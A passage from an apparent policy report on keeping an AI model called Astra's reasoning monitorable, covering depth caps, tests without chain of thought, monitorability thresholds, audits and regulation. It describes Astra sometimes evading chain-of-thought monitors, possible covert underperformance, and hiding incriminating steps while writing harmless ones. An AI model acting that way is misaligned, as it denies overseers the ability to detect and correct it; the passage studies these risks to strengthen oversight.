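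A depth cap is the easiest of these to verify. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report depth for every internal model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. That would reveal a risky design before the company had built a product around it. Outside checkers could interview employees instead of examining the architecture, and employees would also have a way to report false statements. This depends on staff feeling free to talk to outsiders, and the firings at OpenAI will have made that harder, whatever the real reason for them.

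The cap also needs an exact counting rule. Fabien Roger of Anthropic has suggested treating a model as relying mainly on text if it can do no more than 100,000 serial operations without writing text. He counts about 400 operations in one pass through GPT-3, so this cap would allow 250 passes. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives about 8,000 per pass, which would allow only 12. Their measure counts illegible text as readable, and it can also miss the danger when models with deep hidden reasoning start to communicate in vectors instead of words.

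Tests without a chain of thought measure what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, whatever its architecture. Redwood Research proposes comparing a new method's effect on this score with its effect on the model's overall score. A disproportionate rise in the score without written reasoning would be a warning. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison on Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a mode with reasoning switched off.

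A low score could also be too reassuring. OpenAI argued that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. Mowshowitz disagrees, comparing the model to a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook, so he leaves the plot out but still writes down train times. A model might likewise write out the harmless parts of a harmful task and hide only the incriminating part. Tests should therefore include tasks where the model may write freely but has to conceal its purpose.

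A monitorability threshold is the most direct measure of what overseers care about. Guan and colleagues have released most of OpenAI's evaluation datasets and the code for its metric, so an outsider could repeat much of the scoring, but only with access to the chains of thought. OpenAI has hidden these from customers since its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make them look presentable, and the Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending publication for a similar reason. Verification would have to go through auditors with private access.

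The threshold would also have to specify the monitor. Astra could sometimes evade monitors that saw only its chain of thought, but monitors that also saw its actions still mostly caught it. The threshold would also have to allow for a model that deliberately does badly at evasion. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Redwood Research's answer is to test under increasing pressure, first by simply asking the model to avoid the monitor and later by fine-tuning it to do so.

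The last rule would let a developer give up readable reasoning once another monitoring method can replace it. Natural Language Autoencoders and similar tools don't yet meet that standard. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon predicted that monitors based on a model's internals would match or beat chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt replied that this could happen simply because the chain of thought had lost nearly all its value. A substitute should therefore have to match what chain-of-thought monitors achieved on an earlier model with more readable reasoning. Redwood Research describes a suitable test, in which researchers plant misbehaviour in a model and check whether auditors diagnose it correctly.

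None of these rules is enough alone, but the depth figure could determine when the others apply. A company that wanted to exceed an agreed depth would first have to show auditors it didn't choose that monitors still worked. Redwood Research proposes something similar, with outside reviews about every six months and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth.

### Law and company promises

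Mowshowitz thinks that voluntary restraint won't hold if deeper loops work better, because every company will be tempted to use them. He prefers legislation, and would accept a ban on a particular technique if the alternative were a race. He doubts that governments have suitable institutions yet, so he wants explicit agreements between companies in the meantime. He argues that developers should stop building larger models if they can no longer monitor their most capable ones.

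The policy writer Dean Ball also wants legislation, but he argues that independent experts should first examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. He compares the argument over Astra to investors debating a company's finances on social media because no auditor has checked the accounts. Pachocki has called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. They agree on outside checks, but none of them has proposed a number for how much reasoning may go unwritten.

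Companies had promised much less than this by December 2026. OpenAI's undisclosed limit is the most specific promise, and it allows an exception for new evidence of alignment. Anthropic's position is less clear. According to draganover, Anthropic and OpenAI are both discussing a move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, which could mean adding other methods or relying less on readable text. Google DeepMind's researchers published depth figures for the open Gemma models, which shows that a company can report depth, but publishing them doesn't commit Google to a maximum.

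According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), companies following the EU's code of practice send the AI Office monitorability reports like those proposed in the 2025 paper. The office could compare these reports across companies, but filing them doesn't limit how much reasoning goes unwritten. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested Astra directly, but it had little time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have shown more about whether the model can get past monitors in practice.
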